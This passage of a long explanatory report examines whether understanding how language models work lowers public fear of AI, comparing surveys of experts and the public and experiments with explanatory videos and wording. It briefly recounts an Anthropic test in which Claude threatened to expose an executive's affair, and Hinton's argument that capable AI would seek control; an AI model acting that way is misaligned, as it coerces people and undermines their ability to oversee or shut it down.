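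The average stayed the same because readers with different values reacted to the balanced paragraphs in opposite ways. Kahan and colleagues had measured whether participants preferred hierarchy or equality, and individual freedom or collective responsibility. People who favored hierarchy and individualism averaged 2.65 without the paragraphs and 2.81 with them. Those who favored equality and collective responsibility averaged 2.73 without them and 2.57 with them.

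These shifts are small, about a sixth of a point each, and each cultural type had fewer than 100 readers on average. The extra paragraphs also described nanotechnology's consequences rather than how it works. So the experiment is decent evidence that a fair list of risks and benefits won't calm everybody, but it didn't test the effect of explaining the mechanism. A lesson on language models that covers only tokens and probabilities might give people less to take sides over.

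### Education and polarization

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, examined a similar split in the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. People's beliefs about stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change varied with their politics, and all but their climate beliefs also varied with religion. These gaps were generally wider among people with more education or scientific knowledge. The climate result is the least certain because it comes from only 141 respondents.

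The gap did not widen in this way for nanotechnology or GM food. Kahan and colleagues had produced a split by having people read two paragraphs, but such a split had apparently not developed among better-educated Americans, perhaps because neither topic had become a sign of which side someone was on.

Educated people may be better at finding arguments for what their group already believes, or they may be more confident that they are right. "We can only speculate about the underlying causes," Fischhoff told Carnegie Mellon University. Either way, the timing of AI education could matter, because if views of AI become tied to party or religion, people who learn more about it may disagree more.

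### Thinking one knows

The evidence on GM food fits the deficit model better. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, asked 501 American adults how strongly they opposed GM food and how well they thought they understood it. Participants then took a quiz, judging whether 15 statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", were true. Stronger opponents tended to do worse on the quiz but rate their understanding higher. The published statistics give correlations with opposition of about −0.21 for quiz scores and 0.29 for self-rated understanding.

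Fernbach and colleagues found the same pattern for gene therapy. In France and Germany, stronger opponents also thought they knew more, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance. For climate change, neither relationship was clear.

These results support the deficit model's claim that opponents know too little more than its claim that teaching them would reduce their opposition. People who think they already understand GM food have little reason to learn more about it, and Fernbach and colleagues note that there is little evidence that teaching changes attitudes to it much. Some attempts have backfired. The results also give another reason to distrust self-rated knowledge. People who rate their knowledge of AI highly tend to be less anxious about it, while people who rate their knowledge of GM food highly tend to be more opposed to it. People who feel well informed may just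 be surer of their opinions, whatever those are.

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the best-known demonstration of how badly people judge their own understanding in 2002. They called it the illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale running from shallow to deep understanding.
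2. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate that ratings fell by about half a standard deviation. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this, since graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own field.

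*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests that one source of the illusion is confusing knowledge of how to use a device with knowledge of how it works. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a Bluetooth speaker may want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. A person who uses a chatbot every day can easily confuse the two in the same way.

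The slogan "it just predicts the next word" could also create the illusion, because it sounds like a complete explanation. Someone who tries to use it to explain how an LLM writes a working computer program or a rhyming couplet will soon find steps missing. Engineers can fill in every step when they explain a zipper, but they can't yet do this for an LLM. Trying to explain an LLM might therefore make a person less sure that she understands it, and it isn't obvious that this would calm her.

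### Dread and unfamiliarity

Whether understanding a technology reduces fear of it depends partly on what makes people see it as risky. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed this subject in *Perception of risk* (1987). In a study he ran with colleagues, people rated 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. Two broad factors explained much of how risky the public thought they were. One was dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. The other was how unfamiliar or poorly understood the hazard seemed. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of nearly every characteristic. When researchers repeated the study with US residents almost 40 years later, the ranking of risks had barely changed, but dread had become more influential.

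Explanation could therefore reduce fear by making a technology less unfamiliar. That would fit the reports that novices found a chatbot's nonsensical replies uncanny while users with a computer science background treated them as errors. But knowing about tokens doesn't give an employee any say over whether her company replaces her with an AI system. And if she learns that developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, AI may seem less controllable to her than before, so a lesson could increase dread even as it reduces unfamiliarity.

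In the original research, risk experts and three lay groups gave similar ratings of the characteristics, including those of nuclear power, so finding hazards less dreadful doesn't seem to be why experts judge risks differently. Slovic's explanation is that experts base their judgments of risk mainly on expected deaths, while the public gives more weight to the other characteristics. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that most radiation experts consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less risky than the public does, but medical X-rays more risky. A lesson that brought people closer to the experts would therefore make them worry less about reactors and more about unnecessary scans.

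### Where the comparison with LLMs may fail

Learning some genetics can remove one fear of genetically modified food. Some surveys ask whether it is true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while genetically modified ones do. Someone who believes this may well be afraid of eating genes, and would lose the reason for that fear on learning that all tomatoes contain them. Similarly, learning about next-token prediction can remove the reason to fear that a chatbot resents someone, but not the reasons to fear fraud, unemployment or loss of control.

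The larger difference is that experts mostly agree about GM food. Fernbach and colleagues cite a Pew poll in which 88 percent of scientists thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Researchers could therefore treat a person who became less afraid of eating it as better informed. AI researchers disagree much more about how dangerous AI is, so teachers have no similar consensus to teach, and a student's fear may rise or fall depending on who teaches her.

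The nearest precedent in this respect is probably nanotechnology in 2006. Kahan and colleagues had to tell participants that there was no conclusive research on its risks, and reading about the technology did not make people calmer on average.

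## What AI researchers, who know the mechanism best, believe

Most AI researchers seem to think that fear of AI comes largely from not understanding it. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 671 published researchers to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI came from misunderstandings of AI research. Fifty-five percent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". But across the full survey of 2,778 researchers, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction, was 5 percent.

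If knowing the mechanism removed fear and high estimates of AI, AI researchers should be the least afraid and the least impressed. They differ from the public in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't prove that knowledge causes any difference in their views. But the gap in knowledge between them is far wider than the few quiz questions that separated high and low scorers in Tully and colleagues' studies, so if knowledge has a large effect, it should be visible here.

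### Daily life and jobs

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports on Pew Research Center surveys of 1,013 AI experts living in the US and 5,410 US adults, conducted between August and October 2024.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
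| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

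The experts are much calmer than the public about AI's effects on everyday life and work, and the differences are far larger than any that researchers have found between people with high and low AI literacy. However, the experts worry about inaccurate information and bias as much as the public does. Anyone who knows that a model generates its answers token by token, using weights set by training on human writing, has good reason to expect both problems. The experts are also more pessimistic than the public about one occupation, truck driving, where 62 percent of them expect fewer jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public.

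Knowledge of the mechanism may explain only part of the experts' optimism. Pew drew its experts from authors and speakers at 21 conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics, so some of the experts may know little about transformers. Most also earn a living from AI, and people whose skills are in demand can expect to benefit from it whether or not they understand the mechanism.

Among the experts, 63 percent of men expect AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 36 percent of women. Judging by the published figures, about three quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the share of optimists would have been about 50 percent instead of 56, so the imbalance explains only a small part of the gap with the public. But expert women are closer in their views to the average American than to their male colleagues, and it seems unlikely that they know that much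 less about AI than the men do.

### Experts expect more from AI

Forecasts suggest that researchers who know how LLMs work see more in them than the public does. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the future of AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026.

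Panelists predicted when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, while the median member of the public said 2037. Panelists also rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average was about 8.1 and the public's was about 7.3. Among the experts, 57.5 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the US, compared with 42 percent of the public.

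The experts' higher estimates may not come from detailed knowledge of the mechanism. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 120 of the 277 experts were computer scientists or worked in industry. The others were economists and research staff at policy think tanks. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic differences between these groups' forecasts. All of the groups keep up with what AI systems can do.

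So far, experts seem to have underestimated AI, though they could still turn out to be overestimating it, with the public closer to the truth. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the longest software tasks AI could do with 80 percent success would be 3.4 hours long. On May 8, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

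AI researchers made a larger mistake about mathematics. Participants in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem. Three years later, AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP and disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. These researchers knew a great deal about how neural networks work but still badly underestimated what the networks would do.

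### Whether AI has experiences

Experts' beliefs about minds fit the claim better, at least for present systems. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They used "subjective experience" to mean that a system perceives or feels things, such as pain, from its own point of view.

| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | US adults |
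|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The differences in the first three rows are modest, and a test of the two groups' forecasts as a whole found no significant difference. The difference in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance, so researchers seem less inclined than the public to rule out machine experience. If knowing that an AI system is "just" calculation convinced people that it could never feel anything, the researchers' figure for "never" should have been higher than the public's.

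The two groups differed more clearly on whether capability requires experience. Most of the public thought AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of researchers didn't think so for any of the tasks on the list. Someone with the public's view who gets good advice about her divorce from a chatbot has a reason to conclude that it feels something, while a researcher can accept that the advice is good without drawing any conclusion about feelings. Separating capability from experience may be the most useful thing people learn about minds from technical knowledge, and it makes them less likely to attribute a mind to AI without lowering their estimate of what it can do.

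Understanding how the models work could also remove one source of fear. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, compared with 46 percent of researchers.

### Extinction and loss of control

Grace and colleagues asked researchers several versions of a question about human extinction, because wording can affect the answers. Depending on the version, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

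These answers are compatible with the optimism Pew found. Sixty-eight percent of Grace and colleagues' participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Pew would count a researcher as an optimist if she expected AI to cure diseases and make her own work easier, even though she might also think there is one chance in 20 that it ends in disaster.

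The 2023 results are old, but no direct successor seems to have replaced them. In October 2025, AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, described the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon" in its *FAQ*. The November 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for AI researchers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent LEAP figures for slightly different events. The survey, from May and June 2026, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and a 10 percent chance if AI comes to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These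 experts therefore gave a higher estimate of the danger when they assumed more capable AI.

Panelists also estimated the probability that, by 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert put it at 62 percent and the median member of the public at 35 percent. The experts were most often thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. The public appears calmer on this question, although expecting harm is not the same as worrying about it, and people who expect AI to be everywhere will also expect more accidents.

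A similar comparison for extinction would be hard to trust. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary people's estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Many experts take the risk seriously, but it is harder to say whether they fear it more or less than the public does.

Experts also disagree widely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported no agreement about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, though experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. Some of the highest estimates come from people inside the leading companies. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10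 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together. These individuals chose to speak publicly, so their views are weak evidence of what a typical engineer believes, but ignorance of how LLMs work can't explain their estimates.

### Knowing the networks and knowing the arguments

Researchers who know the same amount about neural networks may not all have read the arguments that AI might be dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether this difference explains some of their disagreement about AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) The 111 participants, most of them academics in machine learning, rated their own familiarity with eight concepts.

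Four of the concepts came from machine learning and four from AI safety. Only 2 percent of participants knew at most the name of logistic regression, a basic statistical method. The figure was 63 percent for "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. It was 58 percent for "scalable oversight", ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

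Participants who knew the safety concepts tended to be more worried, contrary to the usual claim that understanding AI reduces fear. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field found that participants' beliefs fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, and that those who saw it as a tool knew less about safety research. Field suggests that much of the skepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with that research.

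The evidence for this is fairly thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation. Only about 25 participants were familiar with scalable oversight, so the 15 percent of them who trusted the off switch were about four people.

Safety researchers may also have produced much of the pattern. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, and most came from the fellowship program that supported the study. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 among academics and 3.6 in industry. If nearly all of them knew about instrumental convergence and most other participants didn't, a rough calculation shows that this group alone could have created most of the correlation. People who worry about AI are more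 likely to become safety researchers and learn the vocabulary, so the worry may well have come before the knowledge.

Field also ran an experiment in which participants read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for skepticism, reading one should have moved people more. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment would have missed a modest effect.

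One of Field's results does support the usual claim that understanding reduces fear. The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, though none of the four concepts was specific to LLMs. In Grace and colleagues' much larger survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. A course on transformers could therefore teach a student nothing about the case for or against worrying.

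### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton helped establish the method that training programs still use to work out how to adjust each weight. Bengio led the work behind a 2003 paper on an early neural network that predicted the next word, and he co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced attention. LeCun developed networks that recognize images. All three understand next-token prediction, so a lack of that understanding can't explain how they feel about AI.

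AI researchers disagree widely about the danger. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Hinton sees a 50 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts LeCun's estimate at 0. Bengio, like Hinton, argues that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

Part of the disagreement is about what LLMs can become. LeCun thinks they won't reach human-level intelligence, because text teaches too little about the physical world and because producing one token after another is a poor way to plan. In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical version of the second point. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

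P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1 percent, an answer of 500 tokens, or about a page, has a 0.7 percent chance of being correct. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a mistake can't be undone. A model can notice an error and go back, or check a step with a tool, and AI systems have written correct proofs much longer than a page. LeCun can still reply that mathematics requires little knowledge of the physical world.

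LeCun, Hinton and Bengio would disagree about danger even if they agreed about LLMs. LeCun also expects people to build machines more intelligent than themselves by methods other than LLMs, but he expects these machines to be safe. He thinks the wish to dominate comes from humans' evolution as social animals, not from intelligence. He expects engineers to give AI systems their goals, add guardrails, and gradually make them reliable, as they did with jet engines. Hinton replies that an AI system able to set its own subgoals will soon find that having more control helps it achieve nearly any goal, an argument known as instrumental convergence. Bengio stresses that nobody has a dependable method for giving a highly capable agent the goals its developers intend, and that companies are competing too hard to wait for one.

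These disagreements are about how future systems will behave and how careful companies and governments will be. Knowing the six steps that produce a token doesn't settle them, though studies of how trained models behave could help.

Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He said then that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He already knew how the networks worked, and he changed his mind because he had seen what they could do and had come to think that they might learn better than brains.

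### Who becomes an expert and who answers surveys

Some of the experts' optimism probably predates their training. A student who finds AI exciting is more likely to spend years studying it than one who finds it sinister, so a survey would find experts more positive than the public even if their training had changed nobody's mind. Fear can attract people too, as it does in AI safety, but safety researchers are a small part of the field. To measure how training changes attitudes, researchers would have to survey the same students before their first course and again years later.

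Experts' views also vary by employer. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Working for such companies may make people trust them, or people who distrust them may stay at universities. But people with a financial interest in AI don't always play down its dangers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. A skeptic could take that estimate as advertising, since it implies that the product is very powerful.

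Worried people may also be more willing to answer questions about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how strong such self-selection could be. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was about 50 percent, ten times the AI researchers' median on a similar question.

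Response rates in the expert surveys were low enough that self-selection could have skewed the results. About 15 percent of invited researchers took part in the AI Impacts survey, 10 percent in Field's, and 6 percent in Dreksler and colleagues'. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who weren't concerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey.

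AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its survey didn't mainly attract researchers already worried about AI risk. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Participants who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines had no obvious reason to seek out a survey about AI risk, yet they gave a median probability of 5 percent for extinction or something similar. The sample could still be biased, because the most dismissive researchers may ignore any survey about the future of AI.

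Of the 2,704 researchers who answered the question about long-run outcomes, 58 percent gave extremely bad ones at least a 5 percent chance. That is more than 1,500 published AI researchers, so even if everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, there would still be a good deal of fear among people who know the mechanism.

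## Experiments that explain the mechanism and measure beliefs

An experiment that explains how LLMs work to randomly chosen people can show how learning this affects their beliefs, unlike a comparison of AI researchers with the public. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test.

### A five-minute lesson

In November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 US adults on Prolific who had no programming experience and rated their knowledge of AI as basic at best. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group watched no video, and the other three each watched a different video of under five minutes, which presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions.

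The machine video is a fair short lesson, though it leaves out post-training. The narrator explains next-word prediction, attention, the choice of a likely word and training on vast amounts of text, with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the..."

The tool video instead lists things LLMs are good for and gives tips on writing requests. The companion video's narrator compares talking to an LLM to talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and calls LLMs "social and intelligent beings".

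Everyone then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). The list included doing computations, remembering things, having intentions, feeling love and getting hungry. There were also a few questions about trust, confidence and general feelings. These are the clear differences between groups:

| Measure (seven-point scale) | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 mental capacities | Companion video 2.76 | Other three groups 2.40 |
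| How human-like LLMs are | Companion video 2.62 | Other three groups 2.15 |
| Trust in LLMs' results | Tool video 4.77 | Companion video 4.31 |
| Confidence in getting LLMs to do what one wants | Tool video 5.39, machine video 5.15 | No video 4.70 |
| Overall feelings about LLMs | Machine video 4.98 | No video 4.48 |
| Confidence in one's own capacity ratings | Any video 4.95 | No video 4.47 |

The machine video did not clearly lower the capacity ratings, as it should have if seeing the mechanism dispelled the impression of a mind. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives an average of 2.80 for people who saw the machine video and 2.89 for people who saw no video. (Both figures are higher than those in the table because the earlier report groups the 40 items differently.) The published standard errors suggest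 that the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.10. The companion video raised the average by 0.48 on the same measure.

Some of that rise may have come from people in the companion group repeating the narrator's claims, since the instructions told viewers to base their ratings on their experience and on what they had just learned. Chen and colleagues checked this by dropping the five capacities that the video mentions, and the difference remained. People who saw the machine video got the same instructions, but they rated LLMs about the same as people who had learned nothing.

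### Why the ratings didn't fall

Many of the ratings were already too low for a lesson to reduce them much. Chen and colleagues sorted the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological ones. Outside the companion group, the emotional capacities averaged 1.62 and the physiological ones 1.12, on a scale that starts at 1. Most of these people didn't think LLMs had feelings. These low averages are compatible with Colombatto and Fleming's finding that most people see some possibility of experience in ChatGPT, since a person who thinks feelings very unlikely might well answer 1 or 2.

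A minority can also hold strong beliefs even when the average is low. Suppose one person in ten rates the emotional capacities a 5 and everyone else averages 1.25. The overall average is then about 1.6, as in the experiment. If the machine video lowered the believers' ratings from 5 to 3 and didn't change anyone else's, that would be a big change in the people the lesson is meant for. But the overall average would fall by only 0.2, which is about the smallest difference that an experiment with groups of this size can distinguish from chance.

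The cognitive ratings averaged 4.47 outside the companion group and had room to fall far, so a floor effect doesn't explain why they didn't change. Learning how an LLM works may raise ratings on some items and lower them on others. Someone who learns that an LLM computes a probability for every word has a good reason to raise her rating for "doing computations", and perhaps to lower it for "knowing things". If enough people did both, the average would stay the same.

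Part of the lesson might also push ratings up. To explain attention, the narrator asks viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, suggests that they "paid attention" to certain words, and says that attention in LLMs works similarly. "Paying attention" was one of the 40 capacities. Comparing a network with the viewer's own mind is a natural way to teach beginners, but it may strengthen the impression that critics of AI hype want explanations to weaken.

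Two other explanations are less convincing. The first is that all three videos had a section on how LLMs learn from data, which may have made the machine and tool groups more alike. But the group that watched no video didn't see that section, and the machine group's ratings were not clearly lower than theirs. The second is that the lesson was very short and Chen and colleagues couldn't make people concentrate on it. A semester's course might do more, but the companion video was just as short and did change people's ratings.

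The experiment is decent evidence that a brief, accurate explanation of how LLMs work does little to reduce how much of a mind ordinary Americans see in them, largely because most saw little of one beforehand. It is much weaker evidence about people who already believe their chatbot loves them.

### Warmer feelings and more confidence

People who saw the machine video felt half a point more positive about LLMs than people who saw nothing. Of the experiment's results, this one best fits the idea that understanding calms people, but participants rated only their overall feeling about LLMs, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A viewer fascinated by next-word prediction might give a higher rating while worrying as much as before about her job.

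It is also unclear whether explaining the mechanism was responsible. Chen and colleagues report no clear difference in feelings between the machine group and the other two video groups, so any friendly introduction to LLMs might have much the same effect. The evidence that the groups differed at all is moderate (p = 0.03). The researchers asked five questions of this type, and if the videos had no effect on any answer, at least one result that strong would turn up about 14 percent of the time. The follow-up study repeated the capacity ratings but not this question.

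The rise in confidence is statistically firmer and a little worrying. People who watched any of the videos were more confident in their capacity ratings than people who watched nothing, although the two groups' average ratings were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44). Some of this confidence may have been justified in the machine group, but about a third of the viewers had just heard a narrator describe LLMs as caring friends. Chen and colleagues suggest that information of any content can make people more confident in their beliefs about LLMs. If so, how well informed people feel about AI is a poor guide to what they have learned, which is another reason to test their knowledge rather than rely on self-ratings.

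### Nine months later

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to new participants in a study of 604 people that mainly tested how much people relied on a chatbot's answers. Participants rated ten of the original capacities, five cognitive and five emotional. The companion video raised the ratings again, and the researchers found no sign that any video's effect had changed since the first study.

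For these ten capacities, however, the cognitive average fell from 5.58 to 5.22 between the two studies, while the emotional average stayed at about 2.2. The cognitive ratings fell even though LLMs improved a good deal over those nine months. Chen and colleagues think growing familiarity may be the reason, but the difference could also come from how they recruited participants. They screened the first group for low self-rated knowledge of AI and the second for infrequent use of LLMs, so the second group could include well-informed people who avoid chatbots.

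The follow-up also offers tentative evidence that seeing a chatbot's errors lowers people's opinion of it. Some participants rated the capacities before they worked through eight answers from a fictitious LLM, and others did so afterward. Half the answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In the tool group, the average cognitive rating was 5.33 among people who rated first and 4.79 among people who had already seen the answers. In the companion group, the averages were 5.83 and 5.41. The analysis was exploratory and showed no clear effect across all the groups together, so the difference may not hold up. But watching a chatbot contradict itself gives people direct evidence about what it can do, while a description of next-word prediction gives them at most indirect evidence.

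### Human-like wording

Many critics blame overestimation of AI on the vocabulary used to describe it rather than on a lack of explanation of how it works. They argue that readers would stop overestimating AI if journalists stopped writing that it "thinks" and "decides". The OECD and European Commission's exercise in which pupils describe AI without giving it human traits is based on a similar idea.

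Emily Bender, one of those critics, helped run an early experiment on the question. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people compared eight pairs of imaginary AI products, such as two legal advice systems or two kinds of drone. In each pair, the researchers randomly picked one product to describe in human-like terms, saying for example that it knows, decides or tells people things, and described the other more plainly. Participants said which product they would trust more for their own use, which would give its users better output, or both.

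If the wording made no difference, people should have picked the human-like description about half the time. On the question about personal trust, they picked it in 51.0 percent of 4,985 choices, which is within the range of chance. Self-described computer knowledge made no difference either. Bender has argued for years that such wording misleads people, so it is hard to accuse the team of hoping to find no effect.

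Some products were exceptions. People preferred the human-like descriptions of two personal assistants, and still did in a second round, when Inie and colleagues swapped the types of human-like wording between products. This suggests that the product mattered more than the type of wording. With so many comparisons, though, a few of these differences could be due to chance.

A bigger weakness of the design is that everyone had to choose one of the two products. Some participants explained that they distrusted both and had picked the one they distrusted less. One would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. A forced choice shows which of two descriptions people prefer, but not whether widespread use of human-like language would make them trust AI more in general.

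Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by asking people about AI before and after they read a text. Their 815 participants, none with a background in computer science, read seven or eight pages taken from published articles. Some read about LLMs and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. Each text came in two versions with the same content but different wording. Where one version says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

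The questions covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, replacement of doctors and teachers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For AI's effect on society, the data were about eight times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made a difference of the size they thought plausible. The evidence favored no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary test that fails to find an effect, though small effects that build up over years of reading the news remain possible.

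The companion video did change people's beliefs, probably because it makes claims about LLMs, for example that they have empathy and care about their users. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording and kept the content the same. A reader probably knows that "the model thinks" can be a figure of speech, like "my phone thinks I'm in Ohio". She is more likely to change her mind if a narrator seriously tells her that an LLM is her friend.

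### A longer explanation and a warning

The LLM texts in this experiment are also a longer lesson than the machine video. They include an explainer on neural networks, transformers and self-attention, a magazine article about how little researchers understand of why LLMs work so well, and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, so the remaining readers had understood at least some of the material.

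A fifth group read about the dangers of AI instead. Their text included a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an account of an Anthropic test in which Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

| Text | AI's effect on society, before | After | Agreement that people may lose control of AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human-like wording | 2.20 | 2.33 | 2.88 |
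| LLMs, plain wording | 1.84 | 1.97 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 2.13 | 2.23 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 2.05 | 2.09 | 2.49 |
| Dangers of AI | 2.25 | 1.85 | 3.07 |

Both questions used five-point scales. A higher number means a more favorable view of AI's effect on society on one question, and more agreement that people may lose control on the other.

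After reading about LLMs, people rated AI's effect on society 0.13 points higher on average, a small rise in the same direction as the warmer feelings after the machine video. But ratings also rose about half as much among people who read about recommendation systems, and there was no comparison group that read nothing. Some or all of the rise could therefore come from reading anything calm about AI, or from answering the question twice. The text on dangers lowered its readers' average rating by 0.40 points, so the gap between them and the people who read about LLMs grew by about half a point.

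The much shorter warnings in Field's experiment did not raise AI researchers' concern by a statistically significant amount. The longer text or the lay audience may explain the difference in results.

The answers about control give less support to the idea that explanation reduces fear. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, so the two sets of answers don't measure change over time. But the five groups can be compared with each other, because they all answered the same statements afterward and had scored almost identically on the earlier ones. Readers of the LLM texts agreed about 0.4 points more strongly that people may lose control than readers of the recommendation texts did. That difference is nearly two thirds of the gap between readers of the recommendation texts and people who had read about the dangers of AI.

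One likely reason is that the LLM readers had just learned, correctly, how little researchers understand LLMs, and one of the three statements was that AI systems may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands. The comparison is imperfect, because people who have spent half an hour on film recommendations may have those in mind when they think about "AI systems", and few people expect a film recommender to resist shutdown. So the result doesn't prove that learning about LLMs makes people more worried than learning nothing would. It does give an example of how an accurate lesson could increase fear, by teaching that training produces something its developers can't fully explain, a fact the machine video leaves out.

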